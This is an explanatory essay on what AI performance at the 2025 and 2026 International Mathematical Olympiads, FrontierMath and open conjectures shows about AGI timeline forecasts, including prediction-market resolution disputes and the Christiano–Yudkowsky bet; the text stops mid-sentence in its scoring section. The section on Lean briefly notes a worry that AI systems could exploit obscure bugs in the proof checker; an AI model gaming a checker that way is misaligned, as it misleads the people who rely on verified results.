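# What AI's results in mathematics show about forecasts of AI timelines

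## The olympiad, research mathematics and the people who forecast them

A forecast of AI timelines estimates when AI will reach some threshold, usually as a probability distribution over years. The most discussed threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Forecasters disagree about its date by decades, and nobody can score their forecasts yet. Forecasts about mathematics are easier to score. In July 2025 AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and during 2026 AI proved some of the best-known open conjectures in the field. Many of the people who forecast AGI had also put dated probabilities on events like these, so we can now score part of their record. How useful that record is as evidence about AGI depends on what the events were and what the forecasters disagreed about.

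### The olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students that began in Romania in 1959. More than 110 countries now send teams of up to six, though each contestant works alone. According to the IMO, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. Out of more than 600 contestants, only a handful get full marks, and in some years nobody does. The IMO's *Regulations* allow writing and drawing instruments but not books, calculators or computers.

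Contestants must write full proofs. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of the seven points, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Each team's leaders mark its scripts, international markers provided by the host country mark them separately, and the two groups then agree on a score.

Participating countries submit olympiad problems together with their solutions, and a jury of team leaders picks six from a secret shortlist. The problems are therefore new to the contestants, but each has a known solution that a very good school student can find in an afternoon.

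Medals depend on rank, so the score needed for gold changes from year to year. About half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The IMO's *Results* show a gold cutoff of 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A student with 29 points would have won gold in 2024 but silver in 2025.

This makes the medal a poor measure of AI ability. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" because the cutoff depends only on how the human contestants do, while people and AI systems find different problems hard. For example, a language model can turn a geometry problem into coordinates and work through pages of algebra, which usually takes too long for a student in the exam. An AI system could win gold on an exam full of such problems without showing much that was new. The test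 would be much harder, at the same cutoff, if the exam were full of hard combinatorics problems, where the solver usually has to invent something.

### Four kinds of mathematical achievement

Headlines about AI and mathematics tend to run together four quite different things, of which the contest problem is only one.

Another is the benchmark problem, which has an answer that a computer can check. The main example is FrontierMath, a collection of 338 very hard problems by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The AI system submits a short Python program that returns its answer, often a single integer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The system doesn't have to prove its answer, as it would in the olympiad to earn more than minimal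 credit, so it can score by finding the right number through a pattern or a lucky shortcut. The answer key can also be wrong. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath to deal with errors in 42% of the problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* open-problems collection is a separate benchmark of problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. There is no answer key, but a program can check a proposed solution. Usually the task is to construct an object that is very hard to find but easy to verify. A failure here is harder to interpret than a failure at the olympiad, since the object may not exist. Epoch AI guesses in *About FrontierMath* that at least 10% of its open problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution of the kind it asks for.

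Most open problems are obscure. Epoch AI sorts its collection into four tiers. To enter the lowest, "Moderately Interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old and have been worked on by at least two independent teams. The first problem in the collection that AI solved came from that tier. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price elicited the solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, and that several rival models then solved the problem too. The solution is new mathematics, unlike a contest or benchmark score. But a problem that only two teams have worked on may have stayed open mainly because so few people tried to solve it.

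That explanation can't apply to a famous conjecture. Epoch's top tier, "Breakthrough", is for results that the median mathematician would want to hear about even from outside their own area. The standard examples are the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) describes a summer in which AI began solving some of the hardest problems in existence. It says this culminated in September, when OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

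The line between obscure and famous is partly a matter of taste. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician on the board that selected Epoch's open problems, told Epoch AI that tastes differ widely even within the board. But the distinction matters a lot for forecasting, because "AI solves an open problem" could describe either the puzzle that Barreto and Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro or Navier–Stokes, and a forecaster could reasonably have given the first a probability of 95% and the second 5%.

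### Checking proofs in Lean

Human referees can take months or years to check a long proof, which delays settling any forecast that depends on it. Lean is a programming language that takes over much of this work. The author, human or machine, writes the theorem as an exact formal statement and the proof as code, and a computer accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but they don't have to check the proof themselves. Some problems are hard to write in Lean, and Epoch AI worries that it may contain obscure bugs that AI systems could exploit. A proof can also pass the check without containing a good idea. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a system that writes its proofs in Lean, correctly proved an olympiad problem that almost none of the contestants had solved.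 Epoch AI describes the proof as a long case-by-case analysis that no human would want to read.

### The forecasters

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy, mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) launched LEAP, a repeated survey of AI forecasts. It defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. These people have shown they can forecast well, but it is much less clear whether their skill extends to events decades away, in a technology few of them have studied.

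Domain experts have the opposite strengths. They know AI, but most have no forecasting record, and publishing papers on one class of algorithm is not obviously good practice for predicting the whole industry. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their own field, and that different wordings of a question produce substantially different results. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked instead about automating every occupation, the same researchers gave only a 20% chance by 2079, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, even though an occupation is just a bundle of tasks.

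Lab insiders, the people who lead or work at companies building frontier models, see the next generation of systems before anyone else. They also have products to sell and money to raise, but ignoring their forecasts for that reason would have been a mistake recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected progress to be slower than it was.

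Some people stake money on their forecasts. On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes 2026 as the year these markets went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry. They cover only a small set of popular questions, and in a later essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander complains that participants game the resolution criteria, the written terms that decide whether an event counts as having happened. Metaculus, a related platform, pools its users' forecasts without a market price. Private bettors agree on terms between themselves. The best-known bet on the olympiad is between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who had argued for years about how suddenly AI would advance.

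LEAP's experts include technical staff at AI companies as well as academics, economists and policy specialists, so any gap between "experts" and "insiders" is between overlapping groups.

### What they disagree about

Generalists have tended to expect AGI later than AI researchers and insiders do. The clearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts forecast and argue with one another over four months of 2022. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster expected an "advanced AI" system, one able to pass a demanding set of tests, in 2060, while the median domain expert expected it in 2046. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. Only five domain experts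 answered that question, so the 9% is weak evidence. All forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than experts do, with median dates of 2047 and 2050 in the LEAP results reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which each group considers about 80% likely. The shorter forecasts now come from company leaders and from forecasters who work full time on AI. At the short end of the range, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), expect that by some point in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI progress, an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

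| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Threshold | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 | Hadshar |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050 | Hadshar |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI does every task better or more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | 80,000 Hours |
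| AI company leaders | January 2025 | AGI, loosely defined | Within two to five years | 80,000 Hours |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Four tests, one of them in robotics | 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in every desk job, for at most five times the cost | Median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
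| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Same as for LEAP superforecasters | Median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that make human ones unnecessary | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

Some of the spread arises because the forecasts use different thresholds. An AI could replace the staff of an AI laboratory well before it outperformed good professionals in every desk job. But only a very long lag between those two events would reconcile 2027 with 2050, so most of the gap looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI is progressing and what obstacles it faces.

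### Why mathematics became the test

Waiting is the obvious way to settle that disagreement, but it is slow. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* appeared, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. The next batch, including the one about Bostrom and AGI, resolves in 2030. Judging sooner whose view of AI deserves more trust requires earlier events to which the rival camps assigned different probabilities.

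Mathematics gives forecasters clear results to test their predictions against. The olympiad takes place every July and publishes its problems and cutoffs. A proof comes with a date, and other people can check it, increasingly by machine. By contrast, two honest people could argue for years after the fact about whether AI had "transformed" medicine.

Forecasts about mathematics are also correlated, at least loosely, with forecasts about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, including on FrontierMath, than people who expected it later. Without this correlation, we couldn't use results in mathematics to judge whose timeline to believe.

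Drawing a conclusion about AGI from a proof takes several steps, each easy to get wrong. The first is to check whether the result meets the forecast's resolution criteria. AlphaProof spent days on problems for which students had four and a half hours, so whether such a performance fulfils a forecast depends on whether the criteria set a time limit. The second is to score the forecasts by comparing each probability with what happened. One event rarely shows much about a forecaster's accuracy, because things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The third is to ask how informative the question was. If a superforecaster and a lab insider had both given an event 90%, its occurrence would not show which of them was the better forecaster.

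Most of the argument is about the last step, generalising from mathematics to everything else. A person who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can hold a long timeline while expecting rapid progress on them. Epoch AI identifies this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose timelines are short, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. Someone with Erdil's view could have predicted every mathematical result of 2026 and still expect AGI to be decades away.

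## What AI did at the 2025 olympiad and which forecasts that settled

Contestants sat the 2025 olympiad on Australia's Sunshine Coast on 15 and 16 July. Within a week, OpenAI and Google had each announced that an AI system had scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff. Many forecasters had made predictions about such a result, but they had defined it differently, so the two scores made some forecasts right and others wrong.

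### Two scores of 35

OpenAI announced its result first, on 19 July. Its system was an unreleased experimental language model. The model read the official problem statements, worked for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI didn't enter the contest but ran the model on the problems independently. Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, and OpenAI posted the proofs online.

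Google DeepMind waited until 21 July to announce its result. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of the Gemini language model that explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. Google had trained it further on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and included general tips on olympiad problems in its instructions. The model also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. Unlike OpenAI, Google had its proofs officially graded. IMO coordinators marked them by the criteria they use for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score.

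Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO's official grading covered the answers but not the system or process that produced them. Dolinar said that the IMO could not validate how much computing power the companies used or whether people had helped, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. This casts little doubt on the proofs, which are public and which any competent mathematician can check. But we have to take the companies' word that their systems kept to the time limit and had no human help.

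Both systems got full marks on the first five problems and nothing on the sixth. That put them exactly at the gold cutoff of 35, so either would have got silver if it had lost one more point. Scientific American counts 26 students, out of 630, who outscored the AI systems. Axios counts 67 gold medallists, so 41 of them must have scored exactly 35, and many of those evidently solved everything except problem 6.

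A year earlier, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reported on two specialised systems. AlphaProof solved three of the six 2024 problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold cutoff. But experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 systems needed no such translation and finished within the students' time limit, which is a bigger change than the seven extra points.

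Formal systems also attempted the 2025 problems. The AI company Harmonic produced formal proofs for the same five problems. The Chinese company ByteDance took part by invitation with Seed Prover, which writes proofs in Lean. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports that Seed Prover solved four problems in three days and earned two points on another, for an IMO-certified score of 30, enough for silver. With more searching, it later proved all of the first five.

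### How the wording decided the outcome

The best-known terms for an AI gold medal came from the IMO Grand Challenge, which researchers proposed. The AI would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean and return a formal proof that Lean could check within ten minutes. It would have four and a half hours for each set of three problems, as students do, with no limit on computing power. It would get no partial credit and no internet access. Its makers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the contest, in a form that others could easily reproduce.

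OpenAI's and Google's systems didn't meet these rules, because they wrote in ordinary language and neither was public. Daniel Selsam, who created the challenge, had considered ordinary-language proofs harder than formal ones. Jason Rute, writing in 2023 in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, recalled that Selsam left them out partly for that reason and said he would resign if an AI managed them. Forecasters who gave the Grand Challenge a low probability were right under its rules, but they shouldn't get much credit for foresight about AI, because the labs did something Selsam had thought was much further off.

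Eliezer Yudkowsky foresaw part of this problem when he and Paul Christiano were settling the terms of their bet. He called the open-source requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop a forecast from counting as true even if the technology existed. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, quotes the exchange. The market was to resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano had put the chance of an AI succeeding below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

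Christiano later posted a long clarification on Manifold of what the short question had left open. He would accept proofs in either formal or ordinary language. A system writing in ordinary language could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one for grading. If a company didn't say how long its system had run, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computation, he would assume that the system had exceeded the limit. "Built before the IMO" meant that the software and computers existed and somebody had already chosen which version to use. A company could not run a hundred versions and report the one that won gold, although a hundred companies could each try once. He would give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt less than a week after the contest and there was no clear sign that it had adjusted the system after a failure.

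The 2025 results fit these terms well. Both companies announced within days of the exam, both reported keeping to the time limit, and both submitted one proof per problem. AlphaProof's 2024 run would have failed on time even if it had scored the missing point. The market paid out to the traders who had bet on gold. (A duplicate of it on Manifold, which no one ever traded on, shows the result as "N/A", but that copy had closed months before the contest.)

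A second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest. It accepted either kind of proof and kept the students' time limit, but didn't require the system to exist before the exam. Instead, it required reliable publications to report the result within a month, to leave little time for the problems to leak into training data. Traders objected that a company could still tweak its system after seeing the problems. The market's creator replied that a stricter rule would be hard to enforce, since most models are secret. He also wanted a result like DeepMind's 2024 silver to count if it reached gold within the time limit.

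According to the same discussion, a formal system can try a billion proofs and throw away every one that Lean rejects, so a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. Somebody has to read a proof written in ordinary language, because Lean can't check it. Nobody wants to grade ten versions of each solution, so the model must judge for itself which of its proofs is right.

Forecasts' outcomes differed most clearly by whether they required the AI to be publicly accessible. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved NO on 29 July 2025, after Google's and OpenAI's gold-medal results. Its creator would have accepted an unreleased model that outside testers could use, but neither winning model met even that lenient standard. The creator pointed to tests by MathArena, a project that runs public models on new competitions. *MathArena* (2025) reports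 that these models scored below 40% on the 2025 problems.

One trader objected that a team had just got gold-level answers from a public model. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Huang and Yang, describes a method in which a model repeatedly checks and revises its own proofs. The method solved five of the six problems with Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in a later version, also with Grok-4 and GPT-5. The market's creator rejected the example because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. The creator argued that people who can look up the answers can nudge a model towards them without meaning to, but offered to refund YES bettors double their missed winnings if the same prompts, on the same models, reached gold or nearly so on the 2026 exam.

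This ruling seems reasonable. Google also gave its model tips, but it described them as general advice on olympiad problems, which is much less suspect than a hint written for a particular problem by someone who had the solution. A slightly different question, Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, could have resolved differently, because it allowed "equivalent performance on these problems after they are released", and Huang and Yang's result arguably meets that description.

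In Struct's real-money market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million. According to its opening sentence, the market would pay out if any AI won gold by the end of the year. But the next sentence left the decision to two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, a separate competition. Neither Google nor OpenAI had won either. Late trades priced YES at a tenth of a cent on the dollar, so anyone who bet on gold after reading only the title would have lost nearly all of their stake.

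Private bettors can avoid such problems by negotiating their own terms. A few years before the contest, Michael Vassar, a former president of an early AI safety organisation, bet $500 against an AI winning gold by 2026. The two sides borrowed their terms from a Metaculus question, which required the AI to take the most recent olympiad so that it could not have seen the problems. They agreed on a third person to settle any dispute and dropped the question's open-source condition, so Google's result met the bet's terms but not the Metaculus question's.

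| Forecast question | Clause that mattered | After the 2025 results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at any olympiad by the end of 2025 | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges it; system built before the contest | Paid out on YES | Manifold |
| Gold at the 2025 olympiad | Report within a month; either kind of proof | Terms met | Manifold |
| Gold by a model that some of the public could use | Outsiders must have had access | Resolved NO | Manifold |
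| IMO Grand Challenge | Lean proofs; open-source release before the first day | Terms not met | IMO Grand Challenge |
| "AI wins math olympiad in 2025" | Grand Challenge or AI Mathematical Olympiad prize decides | YES traded at 0.1 cents | Struct |
| The $500 bet with Vassar | Most recent olympiad; closed systems count | Terms met | Private bet |

Another Metaculus question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), was about a date instead of a yes or no. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots.) In March 2025 its 21 forecasters had a median of December 2025, and the middle half of their distribution ran from June 2025 to September 2026. If the exam had to be new to the model, then once the public models had failed in July 2025 the next chance was July 2026, so a December median could only be a compromise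 between the 2025 and 2026 exams.

### What traders expected beforehand

Some stored copies of the second Manifold market, which covered only the 2025 contest, show prices of 63% and 69%. The price fell for months and was much lower by the time of the exam, so quoting either figure as the forecast before the event would make the traders look more accurate than they were.

| Date of copy | Price of YES | Traders |
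|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | 77% | 52 |
| Spring 2025, after 2 April | 69% | 142 |
| 24 May 2025 | 51% | 206 |
| 1 July 2025 | 44% | 294 |
| 9 July 2025 | 38% | 318 |

The 63% comes from a comment that an automated trader posted on Manifold before the price reached the low fifties. The market based on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet stood at 45% on 12 July, three days before the exam.

The market's score depends heavily on which date's price is used. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens. Lower is better. For a YES outcome, the January price scores 0.05, the spring price 0.10 and the 9 July price 0.38. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so on this event the market was worse than a coin flip in its last week and quite good six months earlier, when it had about a sixth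 as many traders.

It is unclear why the price fell. In the spring, commenters on Manifold argued about the USAMO, the American national olympiad. Leading language models had scored below 5% on it in March, then a new Gemini model scored about 25%, and the market still stood at 69% after both results. In May, Google reported that its unreleased Deep Think had solved a fairly hard USAMO problem, which should have raised the price. The best guess is that the price fell because of a lack of further news.

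Google had published very little about AlphaProof since its silver-level result, as Epoch AI noted shortly before the contest. Traders may have concluded that no gold attempt was coming.

On 9 July, the small market on whether a model published before the contest would win gold stood at 12%, while the market on any AI winning gold stood at 38%. These prices suggest traders thought that if an AI won gold, it would probably be an unpublished system. They were right, though only nine people had traded on the smaller market.

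Not all insiders expected this result. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Noam Brown's colleague Wei recalled that in his first week at OpenAI he thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely".

A forecast that AI would win gold could also be correct even if the forecaster was wrong about how. Before the contest, Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold, mostly by grinding through problems that needed little creativity. He gave a 60% chance that at least one general language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver. Language models then achieved the gold scores, and Google announced no AlphaProof result.

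### How hard the problems were

Three weeks after the contest, Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medals showed little about progress in AI's abilities. He starts from difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On Chen's scale, 5 is an easy olympiad problem, the mid-twenties are medium, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Chen's rating | What the AI systems did |
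|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it by the usual human route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it by the usual human route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it by the usual human route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 exam had five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000, and one rated 50, which had happened only twice. Earlier systems had solved harder problems than the five that AI solved on this exam. AlphaProof had proved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in May 2025. The sixth problem was much harder than any an AI had solved. The exam therefore showed only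 that AI's ability lay somewhere between medium and extremely hard problems, a range so wide that even fairly rapid progress could have gone undetected.

The ratings also suggest that luck played a part in the medal. A system that could solve every problem rated up to 25 and none above would have solved five problems in only two of the 26 olympiads from 2000 to 2025. Its chance of gold would have been somewhat better than that, since four problems were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, but it could easily have won only silver on a more typical exam.

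Ratings are subjective, so Burnham also read the proofs. Problem 3 is about functions f on the positive integers for which f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a). It asks how large f(n) can be compared with n. Setting both a and b to n shows that f(n) divides n^n. The next obvious step is to try a prime. In the main case, f(r) = 1 for every odd prime r, so setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides r^n − 1. No multiple of r divides r^n − 1, so r can't divide f(n). This means f(n) is a power of 2, and a further argument shows that it is at most 4n. OpenAI's model used the same substitution. The problem is hard for a student under time pressure, but at each step the natural thing to try works.

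Problem 1, the easiest for people, gave the AI systems more trouble. It asks about n lines that together cover a triangle of grid points. The key is that when n is at least 4, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller version of the same problem, and repeating this leaves only the case of three lines to check. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's models took paragraphs of algebra. Burnham thinks this is probably because the models lack anything like human spatial intuition.

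Problem 6 was a different kind of problem. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in each row and each column. The answer is 2,112, far below the naive guess of 4,048. Finding it takes ingenuity, and proving that no arrangement uses fewer tiles is even harder. No language model found the number. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model at least detected that it didn't have the answer, which Burnham finds plausible.

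Burnham's argument about what the exam could reveal is convincing, but his own forecasts don't quite fit it. Before the contest he gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Language models solved problem 3, so a prediction market with that wording would have had to pay out. Burnham was using the problem's position as a proxy for difficulty. In most years problem 3 is one of the two hardest, but in 2025 it was easier than its position suggested, so it would be unfair to hold the result against him as a judge of AI.

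### Proofs that were right the first time

The one real advance Burnham sees in the gold medals is in reliability. Each model had one submission per problem, and its five proofs contained no logical gaps. Doing this is much harder than solving each problem occasionally. A model that solves each of five problems half the time will solve all five in about 3% of attempts. To have an even chance of solving all five, it must solve each one about 87% of the time.

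Public models fell well short of this. MathArena gave each model four tries at every problem, and for each try the model wrote 32 candidate proofs and chose one by comparing them with one another. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 in at least one of its four tries and came fairly close on two others. So the ability was partly there, but unreliable even with a good deal of extra computation. No public model in the test solved problem 1.

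This sort of reliability may matter outside mathematics. No program can check an ordinary-language proof the way Lean checks a formal one, but experts largely agree on whether such a proof is valid. Many other kinds of work are also hard to check automatically, though people who know the field can tell good work from bad. If a model can learn to meet the standard for proofs, it might learn to meet the standards for other work too. The olympiad is only one example, with problems of medium difficulty, so it is weak evidence for this.

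However, Huang and Yang's result suggests that if repeated checking and revision were enough to get five correct solutions from a public model, the secret models' advantage may have been largely more computation and better self-checking. The hints weaken this evidence, and GPT-5 came out after the contest, so it could have seen the problems. But the result fits with MathArena's near misses, and both suggest that the public models were closer to gold than their scores below 40% imply.

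The two successes are real, but they are a poor guide to how often such models would succeed, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts went unannounced. OpenAI tested its model privately and could have said nothing if it had failed. Burnham had similarly pointed out before the contest that Google might publish AlphaProof's results only if they were impressive.

### The 2026 olympiad

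The next olympiad, in Shanghai in July 2026, provided much of what was missing in 2025. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in a family from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems for 42 points. Huawei's system Celia also got full marks, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026). The companies received the problems only after the students had finished the exam, and had to return their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said it allowed no human intervention and submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

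Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. The gold cutoff was 29 (Cline, *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, 2026), six points lower than in 2025, so the students seem to have found the exam harder. A perfect score on such an exam can't be explained by five of the problems being easy.

A gold-medal score also no longer required a secret model. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, ran its own test with graders who didn't know which model wrote each proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42, and a DeepSeek model reached a gold-medal score for 12 cents. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and wrote in a LinkedIn post that AFP quoted that all four scored 42.

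## How to score the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

By the summer of 2026, AI could get a gold-medal score for 12 cents. Five years earlier, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both thought AI would probably not get one by 2025, but they disagreed about how unlikely it was and bet on it. They staked what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money. How much credit the winner earned depends on how we score two forecasts that both gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance.

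### How they arrived at 8% and 16%

The bet grew out of a dispute about "takeoff", meaning how abruptly the world changes as AI overtakes people. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy visibly for some years before it became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky expected much less warning. On 22 November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a transcript in which he responds to Christiano's essay on takeoff and then argues with him (MIRI, 2021). They also disagreed about how to describe a slow takeoff. Christiano wrote that AI would affect the world sooner in a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, replied that this was true only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from 2021.

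Christiano and Yudkowsky found it surprisingly hard to choose a prediction that they disagreed about and that would resolve within a few years. Yudkowsky named several events that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy in four years and a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model, but none of these could be settled soon. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a risky prediction, but they found nothing suitable, and the olympiad was almost the only option left.

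In the comments under the transcript, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a run of shocking results in automated theorem proving in 2023, followed by an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. He suspected that the field lacked one key idea, which somebody might already have published. Christiano put the chance of success in 2024 at about 1%, then 2%, and by the end of 2025 at under 4%. A reader pointed out that Metaculus users gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025. Yudkowsky thought that was far too low and doubled it to get his "at least 16%".

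Christiano then went through the exams from 2011 to 2020 and asked whether a very impressive theorem prover could have won gold on each. He judged four unlikely, four tough but possible, and two possible. He had underestimated how often four correct solutions out of six are enough for gold. An AI developer could also try every year until an easy exam came along. He raised his forecast from 4% to 8% and gave 4% to a harder event, an AI solving the hardest problem on the exam.

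Christiano published these numbers as final in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. Both forecasts covered the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025 and required an AI built before the exam. Christiano urged Yudkowsky to name a figure above 16%, which would earn him more credit if an AI won gold. After emailing him, Christiano decided to treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

### Gold, but not the hardest problem

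AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025 on the last exam that counted for the bet. A reader who posted OpenAI's announcement under Christiano's post thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standards but looked very close to a win for Yudkowsky. Manifold's market on the bet had jumped to 93%. A later comment records that the market resolved YES "with Paul confirming".

Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and this did not happen. He had written a rule in advance for choosing that problem. It is normally problem 6, but it is problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra. On the 2025 exam, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6. Both gold-winning systems failed to solve it.

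The rule mattered more in 2024. AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6 that year, as Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* notes. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under the second exception problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof didn't solve it. Christiano wrote the exception because he correctly expected algebra to be easier for machines than combinatorics.

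Christiano was right about the hardest problem, though only by a year, since AI systems solved all six problems in 2026. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for AI solving the hardest problem, so nobody can score the two men against each other on it.

### The arithmetic

The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. Someone who gave the outcome 100% scores 0, someone who gave it 50% scores −1, and each further halving of the probability lowers the score by another bit. A forecaster who gave 0% to an event that then happened scores minus infinity, which is a reason never to forecast 0%.

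The gap between two forecasters' log scores depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. For gold, it is

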